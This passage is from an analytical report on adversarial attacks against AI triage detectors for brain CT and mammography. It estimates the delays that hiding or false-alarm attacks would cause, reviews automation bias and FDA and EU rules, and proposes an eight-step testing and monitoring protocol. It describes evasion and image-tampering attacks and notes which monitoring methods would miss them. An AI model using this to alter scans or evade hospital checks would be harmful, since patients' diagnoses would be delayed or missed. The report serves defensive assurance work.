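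The team tested the detector on 1,795 consecutive emergency patients at a second hospital. Of these, 197 needed urgent treatment, 128 of them for bleeds. The AUROC was 87%. At the chosen threshold, the detector caught 153 of the urgent cases, missed 44 and wrongly flagged 305 of the other 1,598 patients. It was much less accurate than the best supervised product in the Stockholm comparison, but it also detected strokes, tumours and hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid in the brain), though it had not been trained on any of them.

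Two experienced radiologists then read all 1,795 scans in blocks of about 23, each representing the scans waiting to be read at one time. They read half of the scans with the detector and half without it, and swapped the halves at least two weeks later. With the detector on, flagged scans moved to the top of the list in order of their scores and appeared in red.

| Median wait before a reader opened the scan | Without triage | With triage |
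|---|---|---|
| All 197 emergencies | 422.5 s | 70.5 s |
| The 44 emergencies the detector missed | 358.0 s | 449.8 s |
| All 1,598 other scans | 327.0 s | 364.8 s |
| The 305 false flags | 357.0 s | 101.0 s |

### What a hidden emergency would lose

The missed emergencies are a reasonable stand-in for attacked ones, because an emergency that scores below the threshold stays in the ordinary queue whatever the reason. The 70.5-second average in the table includes the missed cases, so it overstates the wait for detected emergencies. From the averages that Lee and colleagues report, the 153 detected emergencies must have waited about 62 seconds on average, compared with 445 seconds for the missed ones. Hiding a detected emergency would therefore have delayed its reading by a little over six minutes.

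Most of that delay comes from losing the time the software had saved. The missed emergencies waited a median of only 71 seconds longer than they would have with no software, because flagged scans had moved ahead of them in the queue.

An attacker who targeted the sickest patients might do more damage than these averages suggest, because the detector saved those patients the most time. The median saving was 350 seconds for patients in immediate danger and 245.5 seconds for those who were urgent but stable.

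### Longer queues

The six-minute delay may understate the harm, because the experiment could not have produced a long delay. The readers spent about 30 seconds on each scan, so they finished a block in roughly 12 minutes, and the longest wait in the study was under 18 minutes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that queue length could change their results.

In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), FDA researchers used queueing theory to model brain imaging departments with several triage products. They found that patients with urgent conditions the software does not look for can face substantial delays. A patient whose bleed was hidden from the software could be delayed in the same way.

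In a simple version, scans arrive at random, one radiologist finishes each scan before opening the next, and all scans take the same time to read on average. Let ρ be the share of the time that the radiologist is busy, f the share of scans that the software flags, and W₀ the average time that a new scan waits for the radiologist to finish the one already open. The average waits are then

- without triage: W₀ / (1 − ρ)
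- flagged scans: W₀ / (1 − fρ)
- unflagged scans: W₀ / [(1 − fρ)(1 − ρ)]

An unflagged scan therefore waits 1/(1 − ρ) times as long as a flagged one. The table uses an assumed average reading time of five minutes per scan, with random variation between scans, and the flag rate of Lee's detector (458 of 1,795 scans).

| Share of time the radiologist is busy | No triage | Flagged emergency | Hidden emergency |
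|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 min | 3 min | 6 min |
| 90% | 45 min | 6 min | 58 min |
| 95% | 95 min | 6 min | 125 min |

The attack adds three minutes to the wait in a quiet department and two hours in an overloaded one. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), also from the FDA, similarly finds that triage helps most where radiologists are busy and short-staffed, so those hospitals would lose the most if an attacker defeated it.

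Delays in real hospitals can be even longer. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* reports that the earlier-mentioned fall from 512 minutes to 19 was for non-urgent scans that the software had flagged. In another hospital, the average wait for flagged outpatients fell from 674 minutes to 70, but it did not fall significantly for emergency patients. Hiding a bleed could therefore delay an outpatient by about ten hours and an emergency patient by much less, because doctors had already marked the emergency scan as urgent.

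Emergency scans can still wait to be read, however. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, radiologists' results for 375 emergency patients took 70.9 minutes on average, compared with 11.9 minutes for the software's. An attack that hid a bleed from the software would have removed a warning that came, on average, almost an hour before the radiologist's result.

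Delays of this length matter. According to *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, half of the deaths from brain bleeds occur within 24 hours, and a growing bleed can cause irreversible damage within the first few hours. But none of these studies tracked whether a later reading worsened patients' recovery, so the number of deaths or disabilities a hiding attack would cause is unknown.

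### When most flags are wrong

Lee's detector raised many false alarms without any attack. With 153 correct flags and 305 wrong ones, the share of correct flags was

153 / (153 + 305) ≈ 33%.

Suppose that an attacker pushes a tenth of the 1,293 correctly unflagged scans over the threshold. That adds 129 false alarms, and the share becomes

153 / (153 + 305 + 129) ≈ 26%.

The share of flags that are correct would fall from one in three to about one in four. The scans came from five months of emergency work, so the attacker would have to alter about six scans a week, and the department would see fewer than four flags a day instead of about three. Staff might well attribute the change to chance or an unusual mix of patients.

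False alarms would add little reading time. In Lee's experiment, readers spent about three seconds longer on a falsely flagged scan. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools for the detection* reports a larger effect from routine use of a bleed detector, where false flags added 1 minute 14 seconds to the median reading time. Even at that rate, 129 false alarms would add less than three hours over the five months.

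False alarms could do more harm if they arrived together than if they were spread out. Lee's worklist sorts flagged scans by score, so an attacker who gave ten healthy scans very high scores would place them all ahead of a real emergency. Readers typically spent 35.5 seconds on a false flag, so the emergency would wait about six minutes longer, the same delay as if the attacker had hidden it. If each false flag took five minutes, the delay would be 50 minutes.

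The more lasting danger is that radiologists stop taking flags seriously. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used a commercial bleed detector on head CTs. Only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 said the time spent on them outweighed the benefits. Twenty said frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions, and some reported consulting colleagues unnecessarily.

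Only two of the 65 respondents said they trusted the software when it contradicted their first impression. If their answers reflect how they work, a correct flag on a subtle bleed may already have little effect on their decisions, and an attacker has less trust to undermine by adding false alarms. However, the survey recorded opinions about one product and did not measure how often anyone ignored a correct flag.

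### The radiologist as a safeguard

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues argue in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021) that experts may easily catch attacks that use invisible perturbations, because the software's answer will not match what the image shows.

Radiologists caught all 45 bleeds that the software missed in the hospital trial by Khoruzhaya's team. In Lee's simulation, readers spent a median of 28.8 seconds on the emergencies that the detector missed, both with and without its help, so they do not seem to have hurried over those scans. But Lee's paper does not report how many emergencies the readers themselves overlooked.

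Other experiments show that radiologists often defer to software even when it is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the readers' accuracy fell to between 19.8% and 45.5%, depending on their experience. The readers chose a category on a scale of suspicion, so a wrong answer did not always mean a missed cancer. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns that even the most experienced readers can show this bias toward the software's answer.

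Experience offered better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, some with false markings from the software. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the markings but in only seven of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 readings both times. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

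The aneurysm result applies most directly to a false-alarm attack, because a false marking gives the reader something specific to misinterpret. The effect of a hiding attack depends on whether the reader takes the missing flag as reassurance. In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, four of the 65 radiologists said they examined a scan less thoroughly after a negative result. People may not notice or admit this habit. Reading times in the Munich study were much shorter for scans with a green "normal" label, which suggests that the habit is more common than the survey found.

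A radiologist offers much less protection if the attacker changes the visible anatomy. Zhou and colleagues used a generative network to remove cancers from mammograms or add them, then tested their own cancer detection software. The software had correctly identified cancer in 44 images, but it called 42 of them normal after the cancers were removed. It had correctly classified 319 images as normal, but it called 209 of them cancerous after cancers were added. The changes reversed 69.1% of these correct answers.

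Five breast radiologists then judged which images in a mixed set were real and which were altered. They recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images, and the reader with seven years of experience did better than three colleagues with 12 to 14 years. Two of the five also mistook more than a third of the real images for altered ones. Later training on 100 pairs of original and altered images helped two of the readers but made the least experienced one worse.

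The mammogram study suggests that radiologists cannot reliably detect altered images, and the later study found the same for wholly fabricated X-rays. The readers in the mammogram study did not make diagnoses, so it does not show how many patients they would have misdiagnosed.

### How the harm depends on the software's job

The same wrong score has very different consequences in the three uses described at the start.

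| Use | Hiding attack | False-alarm attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the worklist | A radiologist reads the bleed later | Other patients wait longer, and staff may start to ignore flags |
| Assisting a reader | The reader loses a prompt and may be falsely reassured | The reader spends longer and may diagnose a disease that is not there |
| Ruling scans out | No radiologist looks at the bleed | A radiologist reads a scan that the software would have cleared |

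When the software only sorts the worklist, the hospital can limit the delay by setting a maximum wait for unflagged scans.

If a detector is used to rule scans out, so that the scans it clears go unread, an attack that hides an abnormality can cause a missed diagnosis instead of a delay. Lee's detector would be unsafe for this use even without an attacker. At its normal threshold, 44 of the 197 emergencies would go unread. At the most cautious threshold tested, it still missed about 4% of emergencies, or roughly eight patients, and cleared only 47% of the other scans.

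### When a score decides how many people look

Some uses of software fall between assisting a radiologist and replacing one. In a Swedish breast screening trial, software decided whether one radiologist or two would read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. Screening with the software detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read every mammogram without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers that emerged between screenings were no more common with the software (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

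The trial's detailed records show what a patient would lose if someone lowered her score. However, the trial did not test attacks, and its software was a supervised product trained on known cancers rather than an anomaly detector.

The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). Only 7.2% of the women's mammograms scored 10, and the system reduced the number of readings by 44.2% (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

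Most of the benefit therefore came from the small group of women with high scores. In the interim results for about 40,000 women screened with the software, 208 of the 244 detected cancers were in women with a score of 10. One cancer was detected for every 14 women with that score, compared with about one for every 5,000 women with scores of 1 to 7.

Suppose an attacker lowers the score of a mammogram with a visible cancer from 10 to 5. The woman loses the second reader and the marks showing where the software found something suspicious, which it provided only for scores of 8 and above. If her original score was in the top 1%, the attack also removes the radiologists' instruction to call her back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

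The remaining radiologist would see the low score before reading the mammogram. Lång and colleagues gave readers this information expecting them to call back fewer healthy women when the score was low and to miss fewer cancers when it was high. That bias helps when the score is genuine, but a falsified low score encourages the reader to dismiss a real cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that sorting mammograms by risk may shift a reader's threshold subconsciously, so the reader may be unable to correct for it.

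Losing the second reader might mean missing roughly 9% of the cancers that double reading finds. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, and the trial's ordinary double reading found 5.1 per 1,000 at the interim stage. The remaining reader would probably still find most of the cancers that a false score hid, unless the score strongly influenced that reader. The trial did not measure how strong that influence would be, because nobody falsified the scores.

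False-alarm attacks would do less harm in this system. If an attack raised the scores of 530 healthy women (1% of those screened with the software) to 10, it would add at most 530 readings to the 61,248 that radiologists carried out. Raising those scores into the top 1% could lead to some unnecessary callbacks, but Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists called back only 38.9% of the women the software had placed in that category.

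In a trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues, no human read the breast examinations that the software rated low risk. This cut the reading workload for ordinary mammograms by 62.1%. If an attacker lowered the score of an examination with a cancer far enough in such a system, no one would read it, and the cancer would go unseen until the woman developed symptoms or came back for her next screening.

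## What assurance clinical deployment would need

None of the main US or EU rules sets a minimum level of attack resistance for medical software. Manufacturers are legally required to manage cybersecurity, and both US and EU regulators name attacks on AI models as a risk. But a hospital that wants to know how often an attacker could hide a bleed from its detector will have to ask for that test itself.

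### What US law requires and what the FDA recommends

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect in March 2023, sets the binding duties. It covers any device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA counts even a USB port as a possible connection, so a detector that fetches scans from the PACS would qualify. To bring such a device to market, the manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security, supply security updates and list every software component.

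The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, explains how manufacturers can meet these duties. It contains only recommendations, except where it restates the law. It is a reissue of earlier guidance that replaced references to an old quality regulation with references to its successor, as Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*.

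Only the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) deals at any length with attacks on the model. It names data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and model evasion (altering an input so that the model misclassifies it). Hiding attacks and false-alarm attacks are both forms of evasion. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider adversarial training and strict checks on incoming data, and explain how they handle any loss of accuracy.

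The minimum tests in that document are fuzz testing and penetration testing, and a detector could pass both and still be easy to fool. In fuzz testing, engineers feed the software malformed files to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. A perturbed head CT is a well-formed file with plausible values in every voxel, so fuzz testing would probably never produce one. Penetration testers try to break into the system, and they would find the weakness only if they were also asked to attack the model.

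This document is a draft from January 2025. In early 2026 the FDA still listed the final version among its lower-priority plans, and the Congressional Research Service's June 2026 overview, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, mentions no final version. FDA reviewers seem to be addressing the subject anyway. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports a sharp rise in their questions about AI-specific threats, including for devices that do not connect to the internet.

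Manufacturers can also use AAMI's *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (2025), known as CR515. AAMI, a US standards body for medical technology, describes it as covering threats at every stage from data collection to maintenance. The FDA added it to its list of recognised standards in February 2026. Recognition does not make CR515 compulsory, but it gives hospitals a document to ask about when they buy software, as Arnett (2026) points out in *FDA Recognizes AAMI CR515 AI/ML-Enabled Device Cybersecurity*.

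### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, legally requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must also take measures, "where appropriate", against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. They must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article gives no figure for attack resistance and does not define "appropriate". It leaves measurement to future benchmarks, which the Commission is supposed to encourage.

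That leaves providers a lot of room for interpretation. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in these provisions and offer their analysis as a basis for standards and measurement methods. The *Article 15* page, a compliance aid from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. A provider could truthfully answer yes after testing only blurred or noisy scans, without testing any adversarial attacks.

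Article 15 does not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists medical devices among those products. A detector put on the market before that date stays exempt, including new copies sold later, until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those sold to public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

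The duties could change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make medical device law the main framework for such products.

No regulator appears to have published a protocol for testing anomaly detectors against attack. The evidence on head CT suggests eight steps, which a manufacturer and a hospital would have to share.

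### 1. State the use and the harm of each error

The hospital first needs to decide which errors matter and what limits to set on them. For a worklist tool, the limit might be the longest acceptable delay for a hidden bleed. For a tool that assists readers, it might be the number of extra bleeds that radiologists miss when the software wrongly finds nothing.

Ordinary safety analysis is a poor guide to these limits because it weighs each error by how often it happens by chance. The FDA recommends a separate security assessment and points out that an attacker can seek out a rare software fault and trigger it continuously. A detector that misses one unusual pattern in 10,000 scans may be acceptable until somebody learns to produce that pattern at will.

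The hospital and manufacturer would complete this step by agreeing on a written statement with numerical limits before they see any test results. Otherwise they could too easily decide that whatever the detector achieved was good enough.

### 2. List the attackers and their access

An attack test means little without a description of the attacker. The FDA recommends that manufacturers assume an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or resend data. It also warns that nobody can calculate the likelihood of an attack from past incidents, so a risk assessment should consider how easily someone could exploit a weakness.

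| Attacker | Knowledge of the detector | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder on the hospital network | Perhaps which public network it builds on | Transfer attack without queries |
| Insider with a PACS account | Sees which scans it flags | A few dozen queries |
| Customer of a cloud version | Sees the result of every upload | Several hundred queries or more |
| Someone with a stolen copy of the model | Everything | White-box attack |

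It makes sense to run the white-box attack first. If a well-designed one rarely succeeds, weaker attackers are unlikely to do better, and a few black-box runs are enough to confirm it. If it often succeeds, black-box tests become essential, because only they measure how much of the risk remains when the attacker lacks the model's parameters.

The list should also record what the manufacturer left out and why. A hospital can then see, for example, that nobody tested the system against an attacker with a stolen copy of the model.

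### 3. Test both kinds of attack at the clinic's threshold

This step measures how often an attacker could change what the clinic sees. Testers need full scans from the hospital's own scanners and a threshold already set using other scans.

For the hiding test, they take scans with bleeds that the detector flags, attack each one and count how many lose their flag. For the false-alarm test, they take normal scans without a flag and count how many gain one. They should report the two results separately, since a combined AUROC cannot reveal which error the attack caused. If a is the share of flagged bleeds that the attack hides, then

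sensitivity under attack = ordinary sensitivity × (1 − a).

A detector with a sensitivity of 90% that loses a fifth of its flags would find 72% of attacked bleeds.

Testers should repeat the attacks with several budgets, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8 HU, because results at a single budget can mislead, as ZARND's collapse between 2/255 and 8/255 suggests. The attacks should change stored values only by whole units. At the larger budgets, a radiologist should check that the bleeds still look the same, because an attack that visibly alters them is a form of tampering. Testers should also test random noise of the same size as a control. If the detector has any defence, the attack must be adaptive.

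Some results would indicate a faulty test:

- A larger budget hides fewer bleeds than a smaller one.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack on the same scans.
- Some bleeds keep their flag even when the attacker may change the voxels without limit.

Each of these means that the attack got stuck, so the detector may be weaker than it looks. PatchGuard's scores on some industrial products rose under attack, which is one such warning sign.

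According to the FDA draft, data from at least three geographically diverse US sites may be suitable for clinical validation, while data from a single site are generally insufficient. The manufacturer would do this validation, but a hospital would still need a smaller test of its own, because its scanners, settings and patients may differ from those at the validation sites.

#### How many scans are enough

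Suppose that an attack fails on all 300 flagged bleeds in the test. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. The same method works when some attacks succeed, although the formula is longer.

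| Successful attacks | Upper limit on the true success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 7.2% |
| 0 of 300 | 1.0% |
| 1 of 300 | 1.6% |
| 3 of 300 | 2.6% |
| 0 of 3,000 | 0.1% |

The limit of 1% applies only to the attack the testers ran, at the budget they used. A better attack might hide all of the same 300 bleeds.

The trials must also be independent, which in practice means testing scans from 300 different patients. Ten attempts on each of 30 scans count as 30 trials, and the attack succeeds on a scan if any attempt hides the bleed. If the testers used three scans from each of 100 patients, and each patient's scans always gave the same result, the limit would be about 3%.

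An average across all bleeds can hide a weakness in detecting one type. If only 15 of the 300 bleeds were thin subdural ones, the limit for that type would be 18%, and an attacker who chose patients carefully would care most about that figure. The sample should therefore include more of the difficult bleeds than random selection would.

A large hospital could collect the scans. The best product in the Stockholm comparison would need about 7,400 emergency scans to flag 300 bleeds correctly. A department that does 100 head CTs a day has that many in its archive from the past two and a half months.

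### 4. Verify the scan from scanner to model

All of these tests concern scans that an attacker has managed to alter. An integrity check, such as a digital signature made at the scanner, is meant to stop those scans from reaching the model. The FDA recommends that devices verify all incoming data and confirm that nobody has changed it in transit or storage. It also warns against relying on cyclic redundancy checks, which are checksums that catch accidental errors but not deliberate changes.

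A certificate from the supplier would be weak evidence that the signature check works. Testers would learn more by trying to defeat the check. They could change one voxel by 1 HU at each point between the scanner and the model, including the PACS archive and any file-conversion server, and confirm that the detector rejects the scan every time. They should also test a scan with its signature removed and an old, correctly signed scan resent as new. To catch the old scan, the signature must cover the patient's identity and the time of the scan as well as the pixels.

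An attacker could also delete a scan before it reaches the detector. To notice that, the hospital has to compare the number of scans each scanner made with the number the detector analysed.

When a scan fails its signature check, the safer response is to send it to a radiologist without a result from the software and to alert the security staff. If the system blocked the scan instead, anyone who could damage a signature could delay a patient's diagnosis.

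### 5. Make sure a low score never stops or stalls a reading

Workflow rules limit the harm even if every technical defence fails. A low anomaly score should never remove a scan from the reading list or delay it past a fixed time, and a doctor's request for an urgent reading should override the score.

Ensuring that the software never lowers a scan's priority is not enough, because each flagged scan that moves up the list pushes others back, as Lee's experiment showed.

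The hospital can't choose the time limit freely, because reordering a queue does not shorten the average wait. In the queueing example above, scans wait 45 minutes on average for a radiologist who is busy 90% of the time, with or without triage. That radiologist could not keep every wait under 30 minutes. The hospital would have to set the limit well above 45 minutes or call in a second reader whenever a scan reached the limit.

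To test whether the rule works, the hospital can use worklist timestamps to count the unflagged scans that exceeded the limit, especially at night and on busy days, when a hiding attack would cause the longest delay. It could also submit a batch of test scans with falsely high scores and see whether ordinary scans still get read in time. And it should switch the software off for an hour to confirm that the list returns to its normal order. Under Article 15, backup and fail-safe plans of this kind are one way to achieve robustness, but they are not required.

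A tool that assists readers needs a different rule, because its result can mislead even a radiologist who opens the scan promptly. The software could withhold its result until the radiologist has recorded a first opinion. This would lose some of the time that readers saved in the Munich study, but they seem to have saved it by relying on the software's "normal" label, and a hiding attack would exploit that reliance.

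### 6. Run silently before going live

In a silent run, the detector analyses every new scan, but nobody in the clinic sees the results. The hospital later compares them with the radiologists' reports. This reveals problems unrelated to attacks, such as a scanner setting that raises every score, before they can affect a patient.

The run should last long enough to include about 100 bleeds. At the Stockholm rate, that takes roughly 2,200 scans, or three weeks at 100 a day. If the detector found 90 of the 100, its true sensitivity would probably lie within about six percentage points of 90%. Senior radiologists should review every scan where the detector and the report disagree, because the report may be wrong.

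Good results in a silent run are almost no evidence that the system can resist attack, since presumably nobody is attacking it. The run gives the hospital a record of normal scores and flag rates, which later monitoring needs. It is also the safest time to repeat some of the attack and integrity tests on the installed system, using test patients.

### 7. Monitor scores and flag rates

Monitoring is meant to detect both attacks and ordinary declines in performance. The FDA recommends that manufacturers watch for shifts in the input data, corrupted data and changes in how people use the software. But it generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices that reach the market through the 510(k) route, which covers most AI devices. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has asked the FDA whether the agency needs new powers to oversee AI devices after they go into use.

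Monitoring how often a detector flags patients can reveal an attack that causes many false alarms, but hardly ever one that hides a bleed. Lee's detector flagged about 21 patients a week. If flags occurred independently, the weekly count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about four. A hospital might investigate when the count reaches 34, which is more than three standard deviations above average.

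The attacker in the earlier example, who added six false alarms a week, would usually stay below that limit in any single week. But over four weeks, the 24 extra flags would equal three standard deviations of the four-week total, giving the hospital about an even chance of noticing. If the attacker instead hid one emergency a week, the hospital would need almost three years to have the same chance of noticing with this method.

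Checking individual cases works much better for hidden bleeds. When a radiologist finds a bleed that the detector scored as normal, someone can rerun the detector on the scanner's original copy. If the original scores high and the copy from the PACS scored low, the scan has been changed. Lee's detector missed about two emergencies a week without any attack, so the extra work would be small. The check works only if the original is untouched and a radiologist finds the bleed.

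To show that monitoring works, the hospital could plant a few altered test scans each year without telling the staff responsible, and record how long they take to notice.

### 8. Retest after each update

An update can remove a detector's resistance to adversarial attacks without changing anything a security reviewer would normally check. The version of RODEO without adversarial training, for example, had no resistance but was more accurate on clean images, so a developer who tested it only on clean images would have considered it an improvement.

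This makes one part of the FDA's cybersecurity guidance look out of date. The FDA lists "a change to an algorithm" among the changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity, provided the software's architecture, structure and connections stay the same, but retraining is one of the changes that matter most for attacks on the model. The list determines how much paperwork a manufacturer submits, and the FDA still intends to consider known security problems.

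US manufacturers can also make some updates without a new submission if the FDA has approved a plan for them in advance. The plan should include the attack tests, with the same limits as before the first sale. Testers must compute new perturbations for the new version, because those made for the old one may fail even if the new version is no more robust.

Changes a hospital makes itself, such as a new scanner, a different reconstruction setting or a higher threshold, also call for at least a partial retest. For instance, if a hospital raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, an attacker doesn't have to lower a bleed's score as much to hide it.

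Even a detector that never changes needs occasional retesting, because attacks improve. The FDA gives yearly testing as an example of a suitable interval.

### How the steps differ between uses

| | Ordering the worklist | Supporting a reader | Ruling scans out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to limit | Delay | False reassurance | A bleed that nobody sees |
| Attack tests | Manufacturer's white-box test, then a short black-box test on local scans | The same, plus a reader study with falsified results | White-box and adaptive attacks by an outside team, on thousands of bleeds |
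| If the integrity check fails | Place the scan by urgency and arrival time | Show no result | Send the scan to a radiologist |
| Workflow rule | Maximum wait for every scan | First opinion before the result appears | Not possible without giving up the use |
| Monitoring | Flag rates and waiting times | Bleeds missed by software and reader | Human reading of a random sample |

The FDA notes that reader studies, which compare readers with and without the software, are usually the main evidence for imaging tools that aid a decision. A reader study that tests for attacks would include bleeds that the software has wrongly scored as normal, mixed with enough correct results that readers keep trusting it. It would measure harm by how many more of those bleeds readers miss with the software than without it. A tool could fail to flag many bleeds under attack and still pass if readers give little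 weight to a missing flag.

Ruling scans out conflicts with the fifth step because it is meant to spare radiologists from reading scans with low scores. Random checks cannot replace that safeguard for an individual patient. If radiologists read 10% of the cleared scans, an attacker who hides one bleed has a 90% chance of escaping notice. The attacker would have to alter 22 scans before the hospital had a 90% chance of catching at least one. On present evidence, no anomaly detector for head CT should be used to rule scans out.

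### Whether the testing is worth its cost

Many hospitals would object that all this costs more than the risk warrants and that the money might do more good elsewhere. No attack on a clinical detector is on public record, and a hidden flag on a worklist usually delays a patient's care by minutes.

Some rough arithmetic supports them. A hospital that does 100 head CTs a day would see about 1,650 bleeds a year at the Stockholm rate, so raising the detector's sensitivity by one percentage point would flag about 16 more a year. At the attack rate assumed earlier, one scan in 100,000, the hospital would face about one attack every three years. Making the detector perfectly resistant to attacks would then protect far fewer patients than making it slightly more sensitive.

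Nobody knows the real attack rate, however, and the FDA's warning about estimating likelihood applies here. The calculation also treats attacks as random. A single attack on a chosen patient, or on every scan during a busy night, could do much more harm than the calculated average.

A better answer to the objection is to match the testing to the use. The FDA takes this approach to cybersecurity in general, and expects far less documentation for a standalone thermometer than for one that controls a treatment. For a worklist tool with a strict maximum wait, a hospital could reasonably accept the manufacturer's attack results and concentrate on scan integrity, the workflow rule and a short silent run. Most of this work also protects against ordinary software failures, so guarding against attackers adds only a modest amount.

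The expensive tests are needed only once per product version, not at every hospital. The computing costs little. Attacking 300 scans of 30 slices each, with 1,000 steps per slice, takes nine million gradient calculations, which would occupy one machine for about 25 hours at 100 calculations a second. Most of the money goes to collecting and labelling the scans and paying people who can design a good attack. Hospitals that buy the same product could share the cost or require the test results before buying.

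Purchase contracts may become more important if regulation loosens. The Congressional Research Service reports that officials considered exempting several types of AI radiology device from the 510(k) process. The duties in section 524B apply to manufacturers who submit a device for review, so an exempt detector could reach hospitals before any regulator has checked its security.
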